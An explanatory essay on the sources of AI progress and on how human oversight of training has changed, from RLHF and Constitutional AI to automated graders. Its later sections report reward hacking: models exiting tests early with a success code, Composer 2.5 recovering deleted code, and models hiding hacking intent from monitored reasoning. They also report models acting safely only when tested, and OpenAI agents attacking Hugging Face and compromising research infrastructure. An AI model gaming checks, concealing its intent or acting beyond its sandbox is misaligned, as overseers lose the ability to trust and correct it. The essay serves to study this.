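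Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much difference this made. They trained small models of both kinds on the same web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At the scale of leading models in 2017, they put its advantage at about 77 times. Their fitted curves show why it grows:

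LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. These figures include only arithmetic. On a real GPU the transformer has a further advantage, because the LSTM reads one token at a time and leaves much of the chip idle.

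### Old methods on new chips, and new methods on old chips

We can use the two curves to estimate how well researchers in 2012 would have done with today's methods, and how well today's researchers would do with only the methods of 2012. The estimates assume two chips running for six days, as in AlexNet's training. At 40% of peak speed, two GTX 580s would do 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, and two of NVIDIA's B200s, a common data-centre chip in 2026, would do about 9.3 × 10²⁰, or 1,400 times as much. The table gives the predicted loss and, in brackets, the typical probability for the right token.

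| | Two GTX 580s | Two B200s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.44 (1.2%) | 3.46 (3.1%) |
| Transformer | 3.80 (2.2%) | 2.87 (5.7%) |

New chips and the new method each help a good deal, and they help most together. New chips with the old method do better than the new method on old chips, which favours the hardware explanation. But the share of the gain attributed to each depends on which change comes first. The next table shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match these gains.

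| Order of the changes | Gain from chips | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Chips first, then the transformer | 1,400-fold | 1,300-fold |
| The transformer first, then chips | 24,000-fold | 77-fold |

Both orders give the same total, about 1.8 million-fold. The transformer is worth 77 times the compute on old chips and 1,300 times on new ones, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between hardware and algorithms, just as there is none to divide a field's area between its length and width. The four numbers in the first table show what each change would have achieved alone.

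The B200 figures are uncertain because they extend the LSTM curve to about 10,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM tested. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, their estimate of total algorithmic progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The comparison also leaves out methods that need a very large pre-trained model, such as reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Pre-training DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One GTX 580 would need about 165,000 years to do this. If anyone could have connected a million of them, they could have finished in two months, and the cards would have cost about $500 million at launch prices. Nobody in 2012 had good reason to expect the purchase to pay off.

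People in 2012 would also have found it hard to recognise the best methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed past advances and found that the largest had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. An idea whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Cheap computing therefore helped people develop the ideas as well as use them, and Christiano's graduate students would have had this help too.

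### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress have the same problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from published models that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold reduction. It still concluded that growth in compute had mattered more than better algorithms. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

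Gundlach and colleagues could reproduce only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain in their small models. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers estimated a 3,360-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data, both of which matter more at larger scale.

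Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on the subject, argues that the headline rates are therefore misleading. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years even if nobody had changed the transformer. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

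Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms and efficiency improved about fourfold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that the estimate double-counts some hardware progress, for example when engineers adapt their code to a new chip and credit the gain to software.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. Another listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser said to give a twofold gain. A member of the research team replied that the study stopped in 2023 because the estimate they were checking also stopped there. A third reader argued that reinforcement learning should count, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one. That seems right if the aim is to explain what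 models can do, but such gains don't appear in the loss on ordinary text.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the original estimate, accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the gains came partly from scale and partly from better data, but he was wary of extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from one set of experiments. He guessed that progress was about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold, when later training stages are included.

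Other estimates differ just as widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach's work, estimates about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for matching earlier models between 2023 and 2025, including later training stages. Much of the gap arises because the estimates hold different things constant. The 1.6-fold figure is more useful for judging progress in ideas about network design and training, and the higher range for predicting how soon a competitor can catch up.

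Byrnes also tried to explain why matching GPT-2 had become about 600 times cheaper in seven years. The factors below are his guesses, and each share is the factor's logarithm as a fraction of the total.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

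If he is roughly right, no single cause accounts for even half of the fall.

### Did the methods win when the cost fell?

Computation became cheaper, but larger budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in the size of leading training runs since 2020. The fall in price therefore explains the early breakthroughs better than the recent ones. A university group could afford the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet, while later training runs depended on money from investors who had already seen deep learning work.

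The success of neural networks also led to better chips. The video game market had funded the development of the GPUs that researchers used in 2012, so those chips were a cause of the shift, not a result of it. But NVIDIA designed the H100's specialized circuits for matrix multiplication for customers who were already training neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues more generally that researchers also shape hardware by writing algorithms that create a market for it.

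The timing fits the argument best in image recognition, where AlexNet won the ImageNet competition only three years after researchers measured large GPU speed-ups in 2009. It fits reinforcement learning less well. TD-Gammon came two decades before the Atari results, and A3C later matched GPU-based systems on an ordinary 16-core processor by using a better algorithm. GANs improved with more computing, but were then surpassed by diffusion models, which need more computation for each image.

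### The case for data

ImageNet also appeared in 2009, so the date of AlexNet's victory is equally good evidence that data was the missing factor. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress in language models is really better data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas the newer Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions.

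Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design. Adding the two gains together explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests they were largely independent.

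This is the best direct evidence that better data helped, but it probably overstates the effect on leading models, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text than small ones do. Filtering can even harm a large model if it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it many times. The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the much smaller 2019 collection, perhaps because the questions were about ordinary English. Patel and Han add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot measure.

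Data is also hard to separate from hardware, because the 2025 text depended on cheap storage and on filtering by programs trained on GPUs. Large models generate much of the synthetic data. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small language model called DistilBERT learned from a larger one and kept 97% of its abilities, using 3% of the compute that had gone into the original. But cheaper chips do not explain the billions of dollars a year that companies also spend on data, including work by human experts.

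### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Two well-known essays disagree about why some methods benefit from cheaper computing more than others. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but then stops helping and even gets in the way, until a simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes it. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and the two general methods he recommends are search and learning.

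Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were held back this way for decades, until hardware built for video games happened to suit them. Other ideas may be at the same disadvantage now, and Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which are meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which could lose to transformers because chip makers have optimised their chips for transformers.

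Sutton's account predicts that built-in human knowledge helps at first, but that methods with more of it fall behind as computing power grows, whatever the type of chip. This is consistent with TD-Gammon, which improved with hand-designed features, and with AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo without training on human games. Hooker's account predicts that the ranking of methods would change if different chips were cheap. The two accounts are partly compatible, because even a general method has to run on chips people can buy.

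Comparing methods at the same number of FLOP ensures that one does not lose merely because it runs slowly on a GPU. The transformer beat the LSTM by this measure, and by more at larger scales, so its success was not only due to how well it suited the hardware. The test is not completely fair, though, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. A hardware lottery can influence which methods researchers put that effort into.

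A better test would be to build a cheap chip that runs capsule networks or text diffusion as efficiently as GPUs run transformers, then compare the methods. Sutton's account gives no reason to expect their ranking to change unless the alternatives also make better use of additional computing. Such tests are rare because a new chip takes two to three years to develop and, by Hooker's 2020 figures, costs $30 million to $80 million. Few companies will spend that much on a method that has not yet succeeded.

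## Human oversight of learning, and which parts of it have shrunk

Human supervision is training signal that people supply directly, such as labels, ratings or written answers. Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system is learning, judge it, and correct or stop it. Many of the methods that spread as computing became cheaper need fewer human labels than the ones they replaced, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people oversee less of what machines learn.

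People can label training data without overseeing what a model learns from it, or oversee the learning without labelling anything. The workers who sorted pictures for ImageNet finished in 2010, two years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so they could not see what the network learned from their labels. DeepSeek's engineers changed what a model learned by adjusting its reward instead of labelling data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the earlier model R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. For R1, the engineers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Performance fell slightly, but people could follow the reasoning more easily.

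### Five points where people can act

People can influence what a system learns by choosing and labelling the data, setting the reward, watching the training and approving the result. The table compares the soybean system from the early rule-learning period with R1 and R1-Zero.

| Point | Soybean diagnosis | R1 and R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Researchers chose the descriptors and a few hundred cases | Engineers chose collections of text and questions, far too large for anyone to read |
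| Labelling | Pathologists diagnosed every case | For most reasoning questions, a known answer or a set of tests took the place of new labels |
| Setting the reward | A rule had to match the pathologists' diagnoses | Engineers wrote rules for accuracy, format and language, and trained reward models for other requests |
| Watching training | People could inspect each rule that the program produced | Engineers tracked test scores, response length and the use of words such as "wait" |
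| Approving the result | Pathologists could read and dispute the whole set of rules | Engineers tested the model's behaviour |

The biggest loss of oversight is that nobody can read everything a large network has learned. Deep learning brought this loss before human labels became less important. AlexNet needed far more labels than the soybean program, yet nobody could tell from its weights what it had learned.

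### What Article 14 covers

All five of these points come before a system goes into use. The best-known legal rule on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, applies afterwards. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

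A company could in principle meet all these requirements with a model that learned entirely from automatic graders. The Act deals with training elsewhere, for example in Article 10, which sets standards for the training data of high-risk systems.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set its starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

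### From labels to preference ratings

AlexNet trained on batches of 128 pictures, so every update used 128 human labels. Labels like these work when each example has one right answer. When there isn't one, as with a request for a short story, people can still say which of two stories they prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such preferences into a reward. It became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

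1. Labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses that labellers preferred.
3. The model from the first stage wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and RL made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point.

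The reward model learns from pairs of responses. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 contains 36. If r_A and r_B are the scores for two responses, the model's estimate of the chance that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the rankings.

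Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. A reward model was therefore a reasonable substitute for another labeller, at least on responses like those in its training data.

In the RL stage, the reward model scored all 256,000 responses, in 500 batches of 512. People had provided 33,207 rankings, and most of the responses they ranked came from models that had not yet been through RL. That is about 66 human rankings per batch, or about 8 per weight update, because OpenAI split each batch into eight.

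The 40 or so labellers also had limited control over the aims of the training. OpenAI's researchers set those aims and decided what to do about the results. OpenAI selected the labellers partly by how closely their rankings agreed with those of its researchers, and wrote their instructions. These put helpfulness first while the labellers were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations.

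### AI feedback under written principles

Large numbers of ratings can make oversight harder, because nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason for a different method, developed at Anthropic. People write a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model applies them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful response, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompt the model to criticise its answer under one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and to rewrite it. The model does this four times for each prompt. A pre-trained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

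In the second stage, the resulting model writes two responses to each prompt. Another model receives both responses and a principle from a second set of 16. One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If this model assigns a probability of 80% to the first response and 20% to the second, those probabilities become the label. A preference model learns from many of these labels and supplies the reward for RL, as in RLHF.

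Bai and colleagues obtained 182,831 comparisons in this way, or about 11,400 for each principle. Their description of the list of principles as the only human oversight is true only of harmlessness, because the same preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which made up 43% of its data. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts that invited harmful responses, and a model wrote the rest. People also made about 18,400 comparisons to evaluate the trained models, which is oversight rather than supervision.

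In those evaluations, crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained a refusal over an evasive one, whereas the older human labels used to train the RLHF models had probably rewarded evasion.

Human and AI feedback also go wrong in different ways. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of these methods, describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. When one labeller misunderstands the instructions, the other labellers' ratings dilute the mistake, but a model may apply a flawed principle consistently to thousands of comparisons.

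### Automatic graders and self-set tasks

R1-Zero also used no preference ratings. In each training step, 512 attempts were scored using at most 32 reference answers or sets of tests, and no person scored any of the attempts.

Some of the tests also came from models. For R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition websites. The sites had not published their test cases, so DeepSeek used an earlier model to write programs that generated tests. The engineers then checked these tests against contestants' old submissions, removing tests that gave wrong results on correct submissions and keeping those that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

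DeepSeek still used people for work that a program could not check. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their examples, and people checked the results. However, DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had judged. That model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order because language models can favour the first response.

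In Absolute Zero, one model sets itself programming tasks and needs no reference answers from people, because running the code supplies them. The table compares the human contribution at each stage on a common scale.

| Training | Human judgements per batch | Human judgements per scored output | How each output gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 128 labels | 1 | Comparison with a human label |
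| InstructGPT, RL stage | About 66 rankings | 0.13 | A model trained on human rankings |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness | None, apart from the principles | 0 | A model trained on AI comparisons |
| R1-Zero | At most 32 reference answers or sets of tests | At most 0.06 | Fixed rules |
| Absolute Zero | None | 0 | Running the code |

These are rough estimates, and the decline depends partly on how one counts. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million labelled pictures about 90 times in roughly 840,000 updates. That is 1.4 new labels per update, far fewer than InstructGPT's 66 rankings per batch. The change in what each judgement applied to is clearer. An ImageNet label described the picture the network was learning from at that moment, while InstructGPT's rankings were used to score responses that no labeller had seen.

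### Human work moved and grew

Automatic graders can score millions of attempts, but somebody has to create the tasks and the graders, and this work has become an industry. In January 2026, Barber and Denain reported in an Epoch AI newsletter on their interviews and correspondence with 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments. The table combines their figures with the cost of a machine-made task from *SCALECUA* (2026), which describes how to train programs that operate a computer.

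| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One task from an environment company | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |
| Working copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One machine-made task | $1 |

Creating a task therefore costs between 8% (200 / 2,400) and 83% (2,000 / 2,400) as much as the computing used to train on it. This range is uncertain because the $2,400 figure comes from Mechanize, which sells environments and benefits if customers think a cheap task would waste expensive computing. It is also uncertain because companies can reuse a task to train later models, which spreads the cost of creating it.

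Professionals do much of this work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that software engineers build the environments, while doctors, lawyers and finance specialists design tasks, write model solutions, decide how to score them and sometimes grade the attempts. In January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, the lists of criteria graders use to score answers. More than 35 companies had formed to sell environments, and OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites.

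Demand grew quickly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at the data company Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By the end of October, the research firm Sacra estimated Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion, or about $250 million a month.

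Revenue is an imperfect measure of human work. An hour of a doctor's time costs far more than an hour of sorting pictures, so spending can rise much faster than the number of hours worked or judgements made. Even so, the growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are disappearing from training.

At the level of whole companies, computing still costs far more than task creation. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second, but it comes from a smaller company and was a plan still under discussion. Research computing also includes pre-training and experiments that don't use such tasks, which helps explain why 5% is below the range for a single task.

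Much of the new human work supervises models but involves little oversight of how they learn. Companies that sell environments often don't know how their customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers ran RL in the environments or used them to produce examples for imitation. A lawyer who writes a task about contracts may never see the model that learns from it.

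Quality control comes closer to oversight. Builders repeatedly test a grader for ways to get a high score without doing the task. If every attempt at a task fails, a second person may try to solve it without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved. Interviewees described this kind of checking as the main obstacle to growth. Experts were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to manage them and to make sure they were not getting a language model to do the work.

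Researchers are now automating both task creation and quality control. In *SCALECUA*, models write each task together with a program that checks the result, and other models look for faults. This took less than four minutes per task on average, and 94.5% of the checking programs ran successfully. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar process, in which AI agents attempt each task six times, three of them with hints, and the results help determine whether to accept or revise the task. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using an AI agent to remove ambiguous tasks and unsuitable tests.

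A $1 task is 200 to 2,000 times cheaper than one from an environment company, but it may be simpler, and a judging program can run and still reward the wrong thing. If machine-made tasks become good enough for leading models, the boom in human task-writing could be short. The companies would still need people to decide which abilities to train and whether the tasks measure them.

### Is a unit test human oversight?

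A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right output. Suppose a programmer writes one and a company runs it on a million attempts during training. There is a good case for calling this human oversight, because a person decided what counts as correct and the computer applies that decision to every attempt. Any programmer can also read the test, unlike the weights in a reward model.

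But the programmer made the decision before seeing any of the attempts. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are better engineered. If the tests don't measure that difference, the reward won't reflect it, and the programmer will not find out unless somebody looks at the code.

The test is therefore best described as a way of setting the reward. It becomes part of oversight if people read some of the attempts that pass and can change the test or stop the training. How well this works depends on how common a problem is. If 1% of attempts pass because of a flaw in the test, someone who reads 1,000 random attempts will see about ten of them. If only one attempt in 100,000 does so, the chance of seeing even one is

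1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

About ten such attempts would still occur among the million. RL reinforces these few successes, so they could become common later in training. People would have to keep taking new samples, because a clean sample from the first day is weak evidence of what the model does on the last day.

### Is a written constitution human oversight?

A constitution covers far more situations than a unit test, but it leaves most of the interpretation to a model. People may disagree about what a wise and friendly person would say, and nobody checked how the model applied that standard in each of 182,831 comparisons.

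Anthropic's experiment includes one clear example of oversight through a constitution. After too much training, models became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The researchers noticed this and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The behaviour seemed to them to improve, but they did not measure the change. With RLHF, the same correction would probably have required new human ratings.

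In the first stage, the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, possibly because the model relied mainly on ideas about harm that it had already learned from text and earlier human feedback. The wording of the principles may therefore matter less than it appears to. Bai and colleagues also warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made. Partly to address this, they had models write out their reasoning, but the models' criticisms of their own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, even when the rewritten answers were better.

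A constitution also affects whose judgement guides training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, who provide evidence, or who have authority of their own. Constitutional AI has no annotators for harmlessness, and its designers choose principles specific enough to reflect some of their own preferences. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and recommended that a wider group revise such principles. Collective Constitutional AI, a later variation, does this by drawing principles from members of the public.

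Publishing the principles lets outsiders dispute what a company wants its model to learn, which they could not easily do with 33,207 private rankings. To find out what the model has learned, they would still need access to it and time to test it.

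## What happens when automated checks replace people in training

The person who writes a unit test or a constitutional principle decides in advance what counts as good work. The model then makes millions of attempts that this person never reads. Some earn a high score without doing what the person wanted, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

### Why graders invite reward hacking

A grader checks only part of an attempt. Tests, for example, compare a program's outputs with the correct ones for certain inputs, so a program that stores the expected outputs passes as easily as one that computes them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a cruder trick, which a programmer reading the attempt would reject within seconds. A model ended the program early with the exit code that signals success, so the remaining tests never ran.

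RL makes attempts that cheat the check more common, and does so fastest on hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 1% of the time, and one attempt in a thousand uses a shortcut that always passes. In 1,000 attempts, about ten honest ones and one shortcut earn the reward. The shortcut is 0.1% of the attempts but about 9% of the successes, and training makes whatever succeeded more likely. GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when fewer attempts in its group succeed, so it reinforces a shortcut most when the shortcut is the only success.

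A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so developers can't avoid the problem by using easy tasks. Better models need harder tasks, and they are also better at finding shortcuts. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, even while the models made real improvements. In one experiment, models that received harmful and harmless prompts in different styles learned to behave safely in test situations and unsafely in realistic ones.

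Learning to hack rewards in one task can also change how a model behaves in others. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, models that learned to hack coding tasks from the company's real training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers had first taught the models about possible hacks, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without that teaching. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom partly reproduced the result at the UK AI Security Institute without using a company's production environments.

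### The leftover files

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

One kind of task starts from a working program with a large set of tests. An AI agent deletes the code for one feature and leaves the rest working. The model in training has to write the feature again, and the tests supply the reward. The number of tasks could grow so quickly because nobody has to invent the problems or grade the answers.

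The deletions sometimes left traces. In one case, a tool that checks Python programs for errors had saved its results in a cache file. Composer 2.5 worked out the file's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form Java programs are translated into before they run, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Although an engineer who had lost a file might be admired for doing the same, Cursor counts these cases as reward hacking because the tasks were meant to give the model practice in writing features, and recovering deleted code let it avoid some of that practice.

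Cursor used AI agents to monitor the training, and they found both cases. This is good evidence that automated monitors can catch subtle hacks that the tests let through. But Cursor does not report how many such attempts earned a reward or how many the monitors missed, so these cases do not show that monitors catch most of them.

Even after a fault is found, a single score at the end of an attempt is a poor way to correct it. Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad step among hundreds hardly changes the reward. For some faults, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. The hint changed the model's probabilities for its next tokens, and Cursor trained the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This makes corrections much more precise, but a person or a program still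 has to notice the fault.

### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and reward hacking is often easiest to spot there. In OpenAI's experiments, a monitor that read the reasoning caught reward hacking far better than one given only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it checked, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini.

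OpenAI also tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor found a hack in the model's reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with more of it, the model learned to hide its intent to hack from its reasoning and kept hacking.

Google later ran into the same problem by accident. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe, a penalty for taking shortcuts was acting on a model's written reasoning, which Google had not intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of it, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. At the start, 11.2% of hacks went unmentioned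 in the reasoning. By the end, 36.4% did. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

Anyone who judged this run by its reasoning alone would have thought it was going well. In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning from the grader. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in this run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

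Such a policy is easy to break without noticing, because any grader that receives the whole response also receives the reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in the newsletter thezvi, lists similar exposure among Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures and adds that it happened "quite a lot".

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, from a testing environment. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down the container service that gives each training attempt a separate space to run in, and later restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment while staff strengthened the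 environments and extended the monitoring.

The pause shows that people could still stop a very large training effort, which is the most basic form of oversight. But they stopped it only after the agents had done something serious, and part of the remedy was to monitor work that existing systems had not covered.

A later restriction shows how limited a partial stop can be. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required it to run in more secure environments. Over the next week, RL computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers found other uses for the chips, and RL computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. (These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of RL computing.) OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how computing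 freed by a restriction is then used.

These details are public because OpenAI chose to publish them. Fortune also reports evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved in a separate incident, which the company had not disclosed.

### How much of the research AI does

The researchers who might notice a reward hack are handing more of their work to AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

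The figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long agents ran, not how much work they did. An agent might spend an hour on something a person would finish in five minutes, or the reverse. At 8 hours per workday, the figure comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each member of the research staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

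OpenAI also estimated the agents' success rates, which generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include many of the messier ones, so the agents may actually need help more often.

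People still made the most important decisions, which were setting research priorities, choosing which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

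Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components are becoming automated. Programming is the most automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. It also cites a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI.

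AI is also used to create more of the environments in which models train. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An employee of a leading company said at the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made himself.

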